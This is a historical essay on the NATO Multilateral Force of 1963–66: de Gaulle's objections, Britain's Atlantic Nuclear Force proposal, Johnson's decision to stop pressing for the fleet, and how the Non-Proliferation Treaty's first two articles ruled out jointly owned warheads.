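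De Gaulle's argument held even if the Americans were sincere. A president might intend to defend Paris and still hesitate when New York was at stake, and he could not promise in advance that he would not. The Russians could doubt him as much as the French did, and the American threat protected France only if the Russians believed it. A fleet that needed American consent to fire would not remove this doubt. Only a French government, deciding whether France would survive, would not put another country's cities first.

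De Gaulle also answered the complaint that a French force would be tiny. He agreed that it would never match the American or Soviet arsenals, but said it could kill "millions and millions of men" within seconds, which an aggressor would have to take into account. France might use its force in combination with its allies' forces, but he called integrating it with them "inconceivable". He doubted that Britain's right to withdraw its force in an emergency would work in practice.

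At Nassau, Kennedy had in a sense already conceded de Gaulle's principle when he agreed that Britain must be free to act alone if its survival was at stake, as Macmillan insisted. De Gaulle was asking for the same freedom without the joint arrangements around it.

The Americans had several replies. McNamara had argued publicly in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous, quick to become obsolete and not credible as a deterrent. Kennedy told Alphand that defending Western Europe was a vital American interest and always would be. This may well have been true, but de Gaulle thought no president could guarantee such a commitment.

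A more damaging objection is that France's argument applies to every country. If France could not leave its survival to Washington, West Germany could hardly leave its own to Washington or Paris. Time's *Europe* found that the French had no answer to how Germany could be kept from wanting the status de Gaulle wanted for France.

De Gaulle had also once been willing to share such decisions. In September 1958 he proposed that the United States, Britain and France form an organisation to take "joint decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons, according to *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967). That would have given France and the United States a say over each other's weapons. Status mattered to him too. Pierre Messmer, his defence minister, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that de Gaulle's main idea was political, and that there was no reason for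 France to go without a nuclear force when the other major countries had one.

Some historians think Nassau persuaded de Gaulle to keep Britain out of the Common Market. Peyrefitte, de Gaulle's information minister, calls this a false idea in *C'était de Gaulle*. He was a loyal witness, but the press conference gives his view some support. There de Gaulle justified the refusal by citing Britain's farming and trade and the danger that a larger community would come under American direction, and he did not mention Nassau as a reason.

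Kennedy tried again in August 1963. According to a newspaper report held by Papers Past, he said publicly that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the American law on sharing atomic information. Within a week, Ball (1963) advised him in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that helping the French programme was not in America's interest.

### What France told Bonn

At first, France did not try to stop others from joining the fleet. In 1963, when it signed its friendship treaty with West Germany, it let Bonn know it would understand if the Germans pursued the project. Kustnetsov dates the end of this tolerance to late October 1964. By then the fleet looked close to being established. In *Memorandum des Botschafters Grewe, Paris (NATO)*, Grewe (1964), the West German ambassador to the alliance, described a timetable, approved by Johnson and Erhard, that ran to the end of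 November or early December.

The French prime minister, Georges Pompidou, then said in a speech that West German membership would end cooperation under the treaty. French officials told Bonn that they would regard joining as an unfriendly act. They threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. France left NATO's military command in 1966, but by then the fleet was no longer the issue.

Erhard was poorly placed to resist. He had promised France a decision by 15 December on a common grain price. The price would hurt German farmers, and he would have preferred to wait until after the September 1965 election. He tried to keep the grain dispute separate from the fleet, but most observers came to see them as a single crisis between France and Germany.

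Ball visited Bonn and Berlin in mid-November. He reported to Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to Secretary of State*, that French threats were helping the Gaullists in Erhard's party. The French were also telling the Germans that de Gaulle would fire his nuclear weapons at the first Russian to set foot on German soil, while the Americans would let the Soviet Union take the country piece by piece. This exploited the German fear of flexible response, but it contradicted de Gaulle's own reasoning. He had argued that an American president might not risk New York for Paris, and by the same logic a French president might not risk Paris for Hamburg.

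De Gaulle offered the Germans a part in the French force instead. According to Kustnetsov, France would provide the nuclear weapons and West Germany the conventional troops. Time estimated that the French force could deliver three megatons and the multilateral fleet 200, and thought that participants would have more influence over the use of the fleet's weapons than of the French ones. Erhard told Johnson in September 1964 that he had rejected the French scheme.

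Ball still believed that Erhard could get the fleet through his party and parliament. But he reported that anxious Germans had repeatedly asked him what Washington was doing to bring de Gaulle in, and that a list of two years' efforts did not satisfy them. He recommended a "big show" of trying to include France and offered to see de Gaulle. As the fleet's leading advocate, Ball may have been too hopeful about the votes, but his account of German nervousness is easier to believe because it went against his own cause.

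### What the British disliked

Britain took part in the Paris talks without promising to join the fleet. According to the State Department, the Conservative government had strong reservations about the fleet's military value and put off a decision until after the October 1964 election. Labour won and had most of the same objections.

One of Britain's objections to the force was money. Britain was already paying for Polaris submarines and was short of both cash and trained men, so a 10 per cent share in 25 more ships was hard to justify. The military objection was stronger. In a proposal from late 1964, the new government argued that the alliance already had enough strategic weapons to deter the Soviet Union. It said the missile ships would be superfluous because NATO could use them only in an all-out nuclear exchange, when it would also be firing everything else. The ships would also increase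 the number of nuclear weapons, which might harm relations with Moscow, and would add to the risk of incidents at sea.

The third British worry was West Germany. Kustnetsov writes that the British did not believe in the German nuclear threat that the fleet was meant to prevent. They thought a limited share in nuclear weapons was more likely to increase German interest in them than to satisfy it. In December 1964 Healey told the Americans that some Germans saw the fleet as a step towards a European force that would have no American veto and that Germany could come to dominate. Gordon Walker added that Britain's own veto would not be enough protection, because one nation could hold out against the others only up to a point.

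McNamara replied that responsible German leaders understood the American veto and accepted it. Von Hassel had told him that the West German government feared its people might demand more if West Germany had no part in the fleet. Both sides were uncertain about future German governments, but they drew opposite conclusions.

The British also feared that if they stayed out altogether, the Americans and Germans would build the force without them and Britain would lose influence in the alliance. They therefore needed a plan of their own.

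### The Atlantic Nuclear Force

According to the text in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the British proposal aimed to give non-nuclear allies more influence over planning, bring the nuclear forces committed to NATO under one control system, and increase consultation about nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The existing nuclear powers had promised to consult the North Atlantic Council before using nuclear weapons if time allowed, but the British pointed out that the allies had no continuous discussion of where the weapons were or what might lead to their use.

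**Forces (paragraphs 2–4, 10 and 11).** Britain would contribute its V-bombers, apart from those it needed outside the NATO area. It could commit eight squadrons, or 64 aircraft, at once, and would replace them with Polaris submarines between 1968 and 1970. The United States would provide at least as many Polaris submarines, making a combined fleet of six or eight boats with 96 or 128 missiles. It might also contribute some of the Minuteman missiles it kept in silos at home. France could add whatever it chose. The national forces would stay committed for as long as NATO existed, and paragraph 4 did not repeat the exception for supreme national interests that Macmillan had won at Nassau.

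**The mixed-manned part (paragraphs 12–15).** The British accepted that the non-nuclear allies could share in owning and manning the weapons only through a jointly owned element with mixed crews, and that the Americans would have to take part. But they called a new force of missile ships the "least desirable" way to do this and did not want to contribute to one on top of their national forces. They preferred to have mixed crews operate Minuteman missiles in the United States, which would not enlarge the West's arsenal. If the Americans found that impossible, the British suggested land-based aircraft and missiles in Europe. They would also consider mixed crews for their own bombers.

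The Americans disliked the Minuteman idea. McNamara said that the United States was redesigning the missile and wanted to keep the changes secret. Ball thought the Germans wanted weapons that were in Europe and not under obvious American physical control. Healey suspected that people who insisted on having the weapons in Europe were usually hoping to get rid of the American veto one day.

**Authority and vetoes (paragraphs 5–7).** A single authority would govern the whole force, and every participating country could have a seat on it. Its members would be the countries' ambassadors to NATO, acting on instructions from home. They would approve targets, release the weapons, develop doctrine for strategic and tactical weapons, and discuss situations anywhere in the world that might lead to nuclear use. The United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have a veto over every weapon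 in the force, and any country in the mixed-manned part could ask for one too.

Most American weapons would stay outside the force, under the President's control. The British raised the possibility of a special committee of ambassadors in Washington that could advise him on these weapons in an emergency.

**The ban on spreading weapons (paragraph 9).** The nuclear members would promise not to pass on nuclear weapons, and the other members would promise not to acquire or control them. The ban would also cover groups of non-nuclear countries. Rusk could not see why including groups mattered, because he could not imagine a united Europe without France or Britain.

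**Command (paragraphs 16–19).** The British wanted a new commander, answering to the authority, rather than the Supreme Commander, who already had a land and air battle to run in Europe. They knew that many Europeans would prefer the Supreme Commander. Countries would give up legal title to the forces they contributed, and the joint owners would assign the force to NATO. The owners would keep the power to take back control in the last resort, so that a NATO member outside the force could not paralyse it.

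| | Multilateral Force, 1963–64 | Atlantic Nuclear Force, late 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | About 200 Polaris missiles on 25 new ships | British bombers, then 6–8 British and American submarines with 96–128 missiles, plus a mixed-manned part |
| Crews | Mixed on every ship | National on the submarines, mixed in one part |
| Britain's own nuclear force | Stays outside the fleet | Almost all of it goes in |
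| Who could stop a launch | The United States, with other members' vetoes still under negotiation | The United States, Britain, France if it joined, and any mixed-manned member that wanted a veto |
| Cost to Britain | About 10 per cent of a new fleet | Mostly forces it already had or had ordered |

### A real alternative or a way to stop the fleet?

A paper from a Paris conference in January 1965, held by IAI (1965), credited Wilson with having "effectively blocked" the American force, but also described the British plan as an attempt to meet everyone's requirements. The plan would put Britain's nuclear forces under some kind of alliance umbrella, let the French do the same if they wished, give the Germans some kind of equality and persuade the Russians that nuclear weapons would not spread.

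A government that wanted to stop the fleet might have chosen several features of the British plan. The British ruled out adding anything of their own to the ships. The Pentagon was unlikely to accept their first choice, Minuteman. The proposed ban on transfers to groups of countries threatened the European clause, which Italy had worked hard for. The plan also reopened questions that the Paris group had been discussing for a year. Kustnetsov writes that the allies spent more than a year on the plan, which delayed any decision on the fleet.

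The main evidence that Britain was serious is what it offered to give up. Under the Nassau agreement, Britain kept control of its nuclear weapons in any emergency it chose to call supreme, but the new plan would have let other governments prevent their use. Healey claimed that Britain would provide a third of the force's power, more than anyone had expected. Gordon Walker called it a great concession to give the Germans control over what Britain contributed. By Bowie's standard the concession was weaker than it looked, because London could still have ordered home British submarines with British crews. The plan also suited Labour, because Wilson had mocked the independent deterrent during the election campaign, and putting it under the alliance would let him keep the submarines without seeming to break his word.

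The dispute over equality suggests that the British meant the offer but had misjudged the Germans. Gordon Walker saw equality as a matter of control, so he thought a German veto over British missiles would make the two countries equal. Ball replied that the West German government's prestige was tied to mixed crews, and that it would look inferior if Britain stayed out of the part that everyone else joined. He had already found the Germans uneasy about a scheme in which the ships were only one element, and very sensitive to any hint of junior status.

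The two readings are compatible. The British probably preferred their own plan to no force, and no force to the ships, so they could offer the plan sincerely without minding much if it failed. The distinction mattered little in West Germany. An American report on opinion there found that people outside the government thought the United States had dropped the fleet under British, French and Russian pressure. According to the State Department, some officials shared this view.

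## Why did President Johnson stop pressing for the force in December 1964?

Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet mainly because he expected a hard fight in Congress over something that few allies besides West Germany were asking for. In December 1964 he told his officials to stop pushing the allies towards an agreement, though he did not cancel the project. No European government took up the effort in his place.

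### The case against going on

Johnson kept Kennedy's foreign policy team and followed its policy for most of 1964. He and Erhard had approved a timetable for the talks that ran only to early December. On 14 November he issued National Security Action Memorandum 318, a directive on the alliance's nuclear defence. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018) reprints the text. Two days after the directive, Ball was in Bonn to see Erhard.

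In the autumn of 1964, Bundy told Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that he, Rusk, McNamara and Ball all saw the fleet as the "least unsatisfactory means" of keeping the Germans tied into the alliance. He added that the fleet was a means and not an end.

Shortly before Wilson arrived in Washington, Johnson asked why Kennedy had been so tentative about the plan. Bundy replied in a second memorandum, headed "MLF—An Alternative View". By late 1963, he wrote, Kennedy felt that the fleet was not worth having if he could get it only through intense American pressure. Bundy admitted that he did not know Kennedy's exact reasoning. He wanted to go ahead "very hard" with Wilson, but he thought Johnson's advisers had not presented the opposing case fairly, so he argued it as a devil's advocate.

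The opponents he listed included both men who had launched the idea. Norstad was now publicly against the fleet, and Bundy thought Eisenhower might be neutral at best. General Lemnitzer, Norstad's successor as Supreme Commander, warned that it would divide the alliance. Walter Lippmann, an influential newspaper columnist, believed nobody seriously supported it except "a few faddists in the State Department".

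Congress was a bigger obstacle, because its committees on atomic energy and the armed services were wary of any treaty that affected American nuclear weapons, and even more wary of amending the law on custody of warheads. Hubert Humphrey, a senator and the vice president-elect, reported that the Senate was strongly opposed. Bundy knew of "not one hardened supporter" there. Some of his colleagues had talked of McNamara winning the senators over, but Bundy warned Johnson that the president would have to do it himself.

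Kennedy used to say that the United States would build the fleet only if the Europeans really wanted it. Bundy pointed out that Johnson could not tell the Senate this, because the Europeans were so sceptical. He would have to argue that, in America's own judgement, the alliance needed the fleet, because without it the alliance might break apart and Germany might rearm by itself. Soviet pressure on Berlin had made such an argument easier in 1960–62, but that pressure had since eased.

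Arguing as devil's advocate, Bundy concluded that going "full steam ahead" would bring Johnson a long political fight, a confrontation with de Gaulle and perhaps a defeat that would damage his prestige. At half steam, he wrote, "there will probably be no MLF, but it will not be your fault alone." This would allow time for "gradual and ceremonial burial", and the Germans would still need the United States. Washington could also offer the allies more consultation on nuclear matters, which Bundy called an inferior substitute but a useful sign of goodwill.

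### Wilson's visit

Johnson and Wilson talked alone for an hour and a half on 7 December. Johnson described the conversation to Bundy by telephone straight afterwards, and the State Department has published Bundy's note of the call. Johnson said it had begun with the British and American elections. He had told Wilson he was wary of "any tall dives" like Roosevelt's in 1937, presumably a reference to Roosevelt's failed attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court just after a landslide victory. Johnson had won his own landslide a month earlier. Johnson had then complained to Wilson about the trouble that Britain's budget and the weak pound had caused him.

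Johnson told Wilson that he "had no intention of forcing the matter now", but he still argued for the fleet. He said the best people in two administrations had found no other way of tying the Germans in. He suggested that McNamara could show the British how to build three Polaris submarines instead of five and put the spare sailors on the surface ships. He also said that he had just campaigned against discrimination at home and could not preach it abroad.

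Wilson said that he had not refused the fleet, only a force without an American veto, and that his answer on the fleet was "maybe". Johnson joked to his advisers that this maybe really meant yes, and added that he "was not in a position now to accept the bargain". His account flattered him, and censors have removed parts of the note of his remarks, but it suggests that a firmer yes from Wilson might not have been enough.

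Meanwhile, in the ministers' discussions, McNamara said he had told von Hassel, the German defence minister, that the Americans were interested only if the Europeans wanted the fleet and would not try to sell it to them. Healey asked whether the past few months could be described as anything less than a selling effort, and the State Department's record contains no direct answer. Gordon Walker said he saw no great rush of allies to join, and Ball replied that "very few things are done by acclamation."

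At the later session, according to the State Department, the British agreed with the Americans that two main purposes of the force were to stop a nuclear partnership between France and Germany and to have something attractive to offer France after de Gaulle. McNamara ruled out mixed crews for the Minuteman missiles, and the British accepted this. Gordon Walker still wondered whether the Germans wanted ships for their own reasons or because they thought the Americans required them. He hoped Washington would tell Bonn that it did not mind which weapons went into the force.

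The American record dates this session to 9 December, but Wilson told the House of Commons that the talks took place on the 7th and 8th (UK Parliament, *Prime Minister and President Johnson*). The talks ended without a decision on either plan. According to the State Department's *Introduction* to its records of the period, the Americans agreed to suspend judgement on the British plan until the other allies had discussed it.

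### What Johnson ordered

On 17 December Johnson sent Rusk and McNamara National Security Action Memorandum 322. He left the November directive in force, except for one action already completed. No American official "in any forum" was to press for a binding agreement unless Johnson specifically instructed otherwise. The United States would respond to the largest possible consensus among interested Europeans and not force its own views on anyone.

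Negotiators could not make an agreement with Britain that ignored Germany's legitimate interests, or one with Germany that ignored those of other European states. They were to urge London and Bonn to settle their differences directly. They were also to avoid quarrels with France, even in private. Any agreement had to leave the door open to the French, and the United States would not sign one until it had carefully explored what they wanted.

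Johnson added that the United States did not need an agreement, even in principle, within the next three months. Other governments were free to seek one sooner, and if they did, he did not want his officials to delay them. But nobody was to give the impression that Washington was eager to act quickly.

The Europeans could still build the fleet under these rules, but each rule removed something that had kept the plan moving. American officials, who had toured the capitals, drafted the papers and set the deadlines, now had to wait for a consensus that did not exist. Britain did not want the ships, and West Germany did not want Britain to stay out of the mixed-crew part of the force, so telling them to agree with each other did not resolve the dispute. The promise to consult France first let de Gaulle delay the plan even though he would never join it.

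Johnson's refusal to build the fleet with Germany alone mattered most, because Bonn was the only government keen enough to go ahead regardless. Max Frankel wrote in a *New York Times* analysis, reprinted by NATO, that the Germans had begun to talk of "going it alone" with the United States. Erhard could still try to lead the other Europeans himself, but he had been looking to Washington for help because his party was split and France was threatening reprisals.

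### The slow end, 1965–66

The fleet's supporters in the State Department did not give up, since they feared a crisis in West Germany if the United States dropped it openly. Frankel thought the delay gave the fleet's opponents time to rally. They included members of Congress who guarded atomic secrets, unimpressed officers in the Pentagon and advocates of arms control. In Europe, France's quarrel with its Common Market partners drew attention away from the question. By June McNamara had proposed the committee of defence ministers that led to the Nuclear Planning Group.

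Before Erhard's visit that December, Johnson's advisers still disagreed about what to tell him. According to a White House (1965) agenda for a meeting on 11 November, Ball wanted the United States to press for a hardware solution, in which the Germans would buy a share of a jointly crewed force. Bundy now argued strongly against this because he thought the Germans were misleading themselves about the force's value, and that it would be wrong to proceed even if the other Europeans agreed. McNamara would support it only if Johnson thought it deserved "intense and continuous US pressure"; otherwise he wanted the government to decide not to expect it. Rusk was content to leave the matter open through the winter. Johnson met all four that day at his Texas ranch, but the State Department's editors found no record of what they said.

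Erhard asked for a hardware solution in Washington on 20 December. In *Letter From President Johnson to Prime Minister Wilson*, Johnson described the request as much more modest than the fleet. Britain would assign its Polaris submarines to a joint force, the United States would match them, and the partners might add other weapons later, but nobody would have to build a new weapons system. Johnson thought the proposal fitted broadly within Wilson's 1964 plan, and that the three governments could work out mixed crews, vetoes and the European clause. He warned of "some problems with Congress" but asked Wilson to join him in a serious effort to respond, because the matter had been "so long in limbo".

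In public Johnson committed himself to much less. In *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Chancellor Erhard* (1965), he agreed only that West Germany and other interested allies should have "an appropriate part in nuclear defense", and he did not mention the fleet. *Erhard on Way Home* (The Press, 1965) reported that the chancellor left without a firm American commitment, content to let the defence ministers' new committee discuss the question. Frankel took the silence about the fleet as a sign that the plan was dead. He wrote that only the American and West German governments had ever been seriously interested in it.

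Wilson's answer in January was friendly. He agreed to deal with Erhard's proposals quickly and said he was glad that nobody was planning a new weapons system any more. Then in March 1966 de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's command, which took up most of Washington's attention. By April Rusk, McNamara, Ball and the rest of Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they should concentrate on nuclear consultation, according to a note to the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*. In July William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the West Germans that official policy had not changed. But he personally saw no sense in holding out for a hardware solution, the U.S. State Department later recorded, because Congress was very unlikely to change the law on transferring warheads.

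### Which explanation fits best?

Disagreement over the veto does not explain Johnson's decision well. By December 1964 the American and British governments both insisted that firing the missiles require American consent, and were arguing only about how permanent the wording should sound. The veto mattered indirectly, because it made the fleet less useful to an ally that doubted Washington. In *A NATO Nuclear Force*, Freedman and Michaels (2019) argue that American insistence on tight control was provoking a reaction, and risked leading one European country after another to want its own weapons.

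Widespread fear of German access to nuclear weapons helps explain why the British, the Soviet Union and many Americans disliked the plan. But Johnson and his advisers wanted the fleet because of the same fear. In his December guidelines, he listed a lower risk of a separate German "nuclear adventure" as one of the main advantages of any agreement. Fear of Germany made it harder to win support for the fleet, but it cannot by itself explain his change of course.

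There is even less evidence that Johnson gave up the force in 1964 to get a treaty with Moscow. Rusk told the British that he wanted to negotiate a non-proliferation agreement within the force first and then widen it. Soviet leaders denounced the fleet, but Bundy thought their opposition was mostly tactical, though based on a genuine fear of Germany. The Polish leader Władysław Gomułka gave this view some support in November 1964, when he told his party that the recently ousted Khrushchev had thought the fleet might help keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons. In 1965 and 1966, the wish for a treaty became a much stronger reason not to revive the plan.

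The evidence is strongest for two explanations, weak European demand and opposition in Congress, which are hard to separate. If several allied governments had openly asked for the fleet, Johnson could have taken Kennedy's argument to the Senate. Without them, he would have had to use up his own influence to win approval, and his remark to Wilson about tall dives shows that he had this in mind. A speaker at the Paris meeting of January 1965, whose minutes IAI holds, credited Wilson with persuading Johnson "to put it on ice". British reluctance certainly made delay easier to justify, but Johnson had Bundy's warning about the Senate before he met Wilson.

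The plan's earlier progress is harder to explain. The political scientist John Steinbruner made the plan the main case study of his book *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974). He argued that people dealing with uncertain and conflicting aims usually hold on to a simple set of beliefs, take in the evidence that fits, and come to think that one policy will serve all their aims, rather than weighing the aims against each other as theories of rational choice assume. In his account, the fleet's committed supporters in the State Department thought this way, while presidents, who had less time and heard from rival camps, tended to move between their advisers' views.

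This fits the records of 1964 quite well. Supporters expected the same ships to serve several aims that required different rules of control. They also treated German interest as proof of European demand, although Gordon Walker suspected the Germans might be asking for what they thought Washington wanted. After seeing Erhard in November, Ball proposed sending a high-powered team to Bonn to educate the chancellor and some of his colleagues about strategy. But Ball had also reported German nervousness frankly, and an advocate who saw all the difficulties and still thought the fleet worthwhile would have behaved in much the same way.

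## How did the non-proliferation treaty close off joint ownership?

In July 1966 William Foster, who was negotiating with the Soviet Union over a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, told the West Germans that he saw no sense in holding out for a share in owning them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature two years later and came into force in March 1970. Its first two articles forbid countries with nuclear weapons to hand them, or control over them, to anyone else, including an alliance. The treaty therefore ruled out the fleet, which Johnson had stopped pressing for in 1964 but had left the allies free to build.

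### The Soviet objection

Soviet officials argued that the fleet would spread nuclear weapons. In April 1963 Rusk showed the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a short draft treaty, with an explanation that left either side's alliance free to create a multilateral force. Dobrynin replied that the United States was itself beginning the proliferation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*. Alberque reports that he also expected West Germany to try to remove the American veto by replacing unanimity with majority voting. This fear was reasonable, since von Hassel seems to have hoped for majority voting.

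Other Soviet officials objected to Germans having any contact with the weapons. Georgi Kornienko, a Soviet diplomat, warned the Americans that the fleet would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", according to the National Security Archive. Gromyko told Rusk that it made no significant difference whether the Germans on a nuclear-armed ship served beside Americans and British, according to *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), the Soviet summary of their talks.

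Khrushchev had been more flexible in private. In October 1963 he told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would accept NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty constrained West Germany. Gomułka, the Polish leader, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. Within weeks Gromyko told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if the Americans dropped the fleet. Alberque thinks that pressure from Poland and East Germany helped harden the Soviet position, and that this pressure grew after Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

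### The American reply

The Americans defined proliferation by who could fire the weapons. In a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1966, Johnson wrote that proliferation happened when a non-nuclear country got its own national capability, or "the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons" without an existing nuclear power's explicit agreement. By this definition, a fleet under an American veto would not count as proliferation, because no additional government could fire its weapons without American consent.

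American delegates had already made this case at the disarmament conference in Geneva in July 1964, according to *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Profileration 1964/1965*, a set of extracts from NATO's records. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, answered that no agreement was possible until the West gave up the idea. The Mexican delegate said that Soviet opposition to the fleet was the only obstacle, but warned that the other side might build one of its own.

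The American reply was sound for the fleet as Washington proposed it, but weaker for any later version of the fleet, because Moscow had no guarantee that a later president would not use the European clause to give up the veto.

### The rival drafts of 1965

In August 1965 the United States presented its first full draft treaty to the 18-nation conference in Geneva. The draft would have barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear state", directly or through an alliance, and from increasing the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". Both rules would have allowed a jointly owned fleet under an American veto, because neither the fleet nor its members could have fired independently.

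The Soviet draft followed in September. It denied non-nuclear countries "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". The Soviet explanation mentioned only the Multilateral Force and the British alternative, but the words seemed to cover much more. Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House national security staff, thought they would prohibit NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to use American warheads. He also saw a possible bargain in which Moscow would drop this language if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force.

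West Germany wanted NATO to settle its nuclear question before anyone signed a non-proliferation treaty. In July 1965 its representative told the North Atlantic Council that Moscow would probably resist any joint force even more strongly once a treaty was in force. The Dutch representative opposed putting either problem first. The German worry about the order proved justified, because by the time NATO had a settled answer, at the end of 1966, the Americans and Russians had agreed on wording that ruled out joint ownership.

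In November 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty "void of any loop-holes" through which nuclear weapons could spread directly or indirectly. The resolution passed by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions, according to the text NATO reprints. Rusk quoted the phrase to Dobrynin as a reason to agree on a treaty quickly, and Kosygin quoted it to Johnson as a reason to rule out any German access. Rusk also told Dobrynin that if the real Soviet objection was to NATO itself, "we could not help them."

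### New York, September 1966

Rusk and Gromyko discussed the question in New York, where both were attending the General Assembly. On 22 September Gromyko asked whether plans for a multilateral or Atlantic force still existed. He said Moscow would be fully satisfied if they did not and if the Americans would accept a ban on direct and indirect transfer. In the State Department record, Rusk avoided the question and said that only the President could order the firing of American weapons. According to the Soviet summary, Rusk said that he too did not know whether the plans still existed.

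Rusk also said that the Americans had not yet discussed the new approach with their allies, and he asked for complete discretion. He reserved the right to consult them before the United States gave its final agreement. The United States was therefore offering its allies more consultation while working out, without them, which nuclear arrangements they could have.

Most of the argument on 24 September was about whether an alliance could receive nuclear weapons as a body. The Americans were willing to ban transfers to a country *through* an alliance, but Gromyko also wanted to ban transfers *to* the alliance. According to a U.S. State Department document, he regarded NATO as sixteen entities, the fifteen members and the alliance itself. Rusk replied that the alliance did not exist apart from its members. Rusk had been just as puzzled in 1964, when the British wanted their own ban to cover groups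 of countries. But the distinction was central to the fleet, because its warheads would have belonged to the group and not to any one member.

The negotiators had three drafts of Article I in front of them, according to the State Department record of the dinner:

- The first added a ban on transferring control over the weapons and dropped two disputed terms, "access" and the "right to fire".
- The second, from the Soviet side, named military alliances and groups of states as forbidden recipients.
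- The third named nobody and prohibited transfer "to any recipient whatsoever".

Foster admitted that the second draft agreed fully with American law, but said accepting it would be politically unwise. In the Soviet summary, he said more frankly that accepting it would "rub salt in the wound", because it would openly ban a multilateral or Atlantic force. Erhard was about to arrive in Washington, and the third draft would let Johnson rule out the fleet without saying so in the treaty. Gromyko first objected that the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" might prohibit a country from transferring weapons to itself.

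Gromyko gave way on consultation. When Rusk raised it, Gromyko said he would not bring it into the treaty, which should state what it prohibited rather than what it allowed. Both the American and Soviet records report this.

A joint working group finished the two articles by 30 September. According to Alberque, the Soviet negotiators dropped their proposed bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, on training information and on placing weapons in allied countries, and the Americans accepted wording that ruled out joint forces. Erhard had meanwhile told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer, as long as the German people knew what voice they would have in nuclear strategy.

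### What the articles bar

Under Article I, a nuclear power promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or "control over such weapons" to "any recipient whatsoever". It also promises not to help a non-nuclear country make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear country promises not to receive such weapons or control "from any transferor whatsoever", and not to make or otherwise acquire them.

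| Arrangement | American draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 | Final articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an ally its own nuclear weapons | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Joint ownership of warheads under an American veto | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| American warheads stored in Europe for allied aircraft | Allowed | Barred, as Keeny read it | Left alone, on the American reading |
| Consultation and planning | Allowed | Unclear | Left alone |

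Under the final treaty, an American veto over firing was no longer enough to make a joint force lawful. In 1965 the Americans had judged such a force by whether it let a new government or organisation fire nuclear weapons independently. The final articles also forbid transferring the weapons themselves, so a fleet that owned its warheads would break the treaty even if it could never fire them without the President's consent.

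The treaty still allowed some arrangements that had been called a joint force. On 15 October Rusk assured Johnson that the text would permit a multilateral body with non-nuclear members, as long as it did not own the warheads. The allies could in principle have bought ships and missiles together while the United States kept the warheads, but this would have been little more than a dual-key arrangement at sea.

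### The answers to the allies

The West Germans wanted to know exactly what Moscow had accepted. Foster went to Bonn in January 1967 and answered twelve questions, explaining that Washington and Moscow had agreed the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The Americans later reduced the list to four questions, discussed the answers with the allies, and gave them to the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 28 April. Alberque reprints the text.

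1. **What may a country transfer?** The ban covers bombs and warheads and control over them. It does not cover aircraft, missiles or other means of delivery.
2. **May NATO members consult and plan together?** The treaty does not deal with this, as long as it leads to no transfer of weapons or control.
3. **May the United States keep its weapons in allied countries?** Yes, because no transfer takes place "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would "no longer be controlling".
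4. **Could a united Europe have nuclear weapons?** A new federated state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. It would have to control its own defence and all foreign policy that affected its external security, but it would not need to take over every function of government.

In practice the fourth answer meant that a European federation could inherit the weapons of Britain or France. The European clause, by contrast, would have let Europeans begin with a jointly owned fleet and later, with American agreement, remove the American veto. The treaty ruled out the fleet, because its ban covered "a multilateral entity". It also ruled out removing the veto, since the United States could not give control of its own weapons even to a united Europe. Europeans would now have to unite, with a nuclear power among them, before they could own any nuclear weapons together.

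The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, took the document without comment. Soviet negotiators had objected in June 1966 to nuclear status for a European federation, but they did not contest the answer. American officials had hoped for this silence, and Rusk had warned that a public contradiction would give opponents in Germany and Italy a pretext for rejecting the treaty. According to the U.S. State Department, American officials had prepared a reply in March that began "We can never be sure", for anyone who asked how they could be sure that the Soviets would not interpret the treaty differently.

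### Russia's charge

Russia first made the accusation at the treaty's meetings in 2014 and repeated it at the review conference of April 2015. Its representative, Mikhail Ulyanov, said NATO breaks both articles when "servicemen from NATO non-nuclear weapon States are trained to apply nuclear weapons" and take part in nuclear planning.

Alberque replies that American and Soviet negotiators worded the treaty so that NATO's arrangements could continue. He was a NATO arms control official when he published this argument in 2017, though he wrote in a personal capacity. His case is very strong on planning, because Gromyko's statement that he would not bring consultation into the treaty also appears in the Soviet summary, which the Russian foreign ministry published in 2020.

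The best evidence on training and stored weapons is that, according to American notes, Soviet negotiators proposed to ban both and then withdrew the wording. When Rusk asked whether the Polaris submarines already assigned to NATO would break the treaty, Gromyko said he did not know and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements. But he had also insisted that neither side sign a text open to two interpretations, so he had good reason to object if he rejected the American answers.

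The American position is weakest on wartime use. If the President released a bomb to an allied pilot, the pilot's country would seem to receive a nuclear weapon. The Americans answered that the treaty would no longer apply by then, but Articles I and II contain no exception for war. Rusk told Gromyko that if war came "all bets were off". Alberque treats this as agreed by both sides, but in the American record Gromyko replied only that these were "political considerations", and the exchange does not appear in the Soviet summary.

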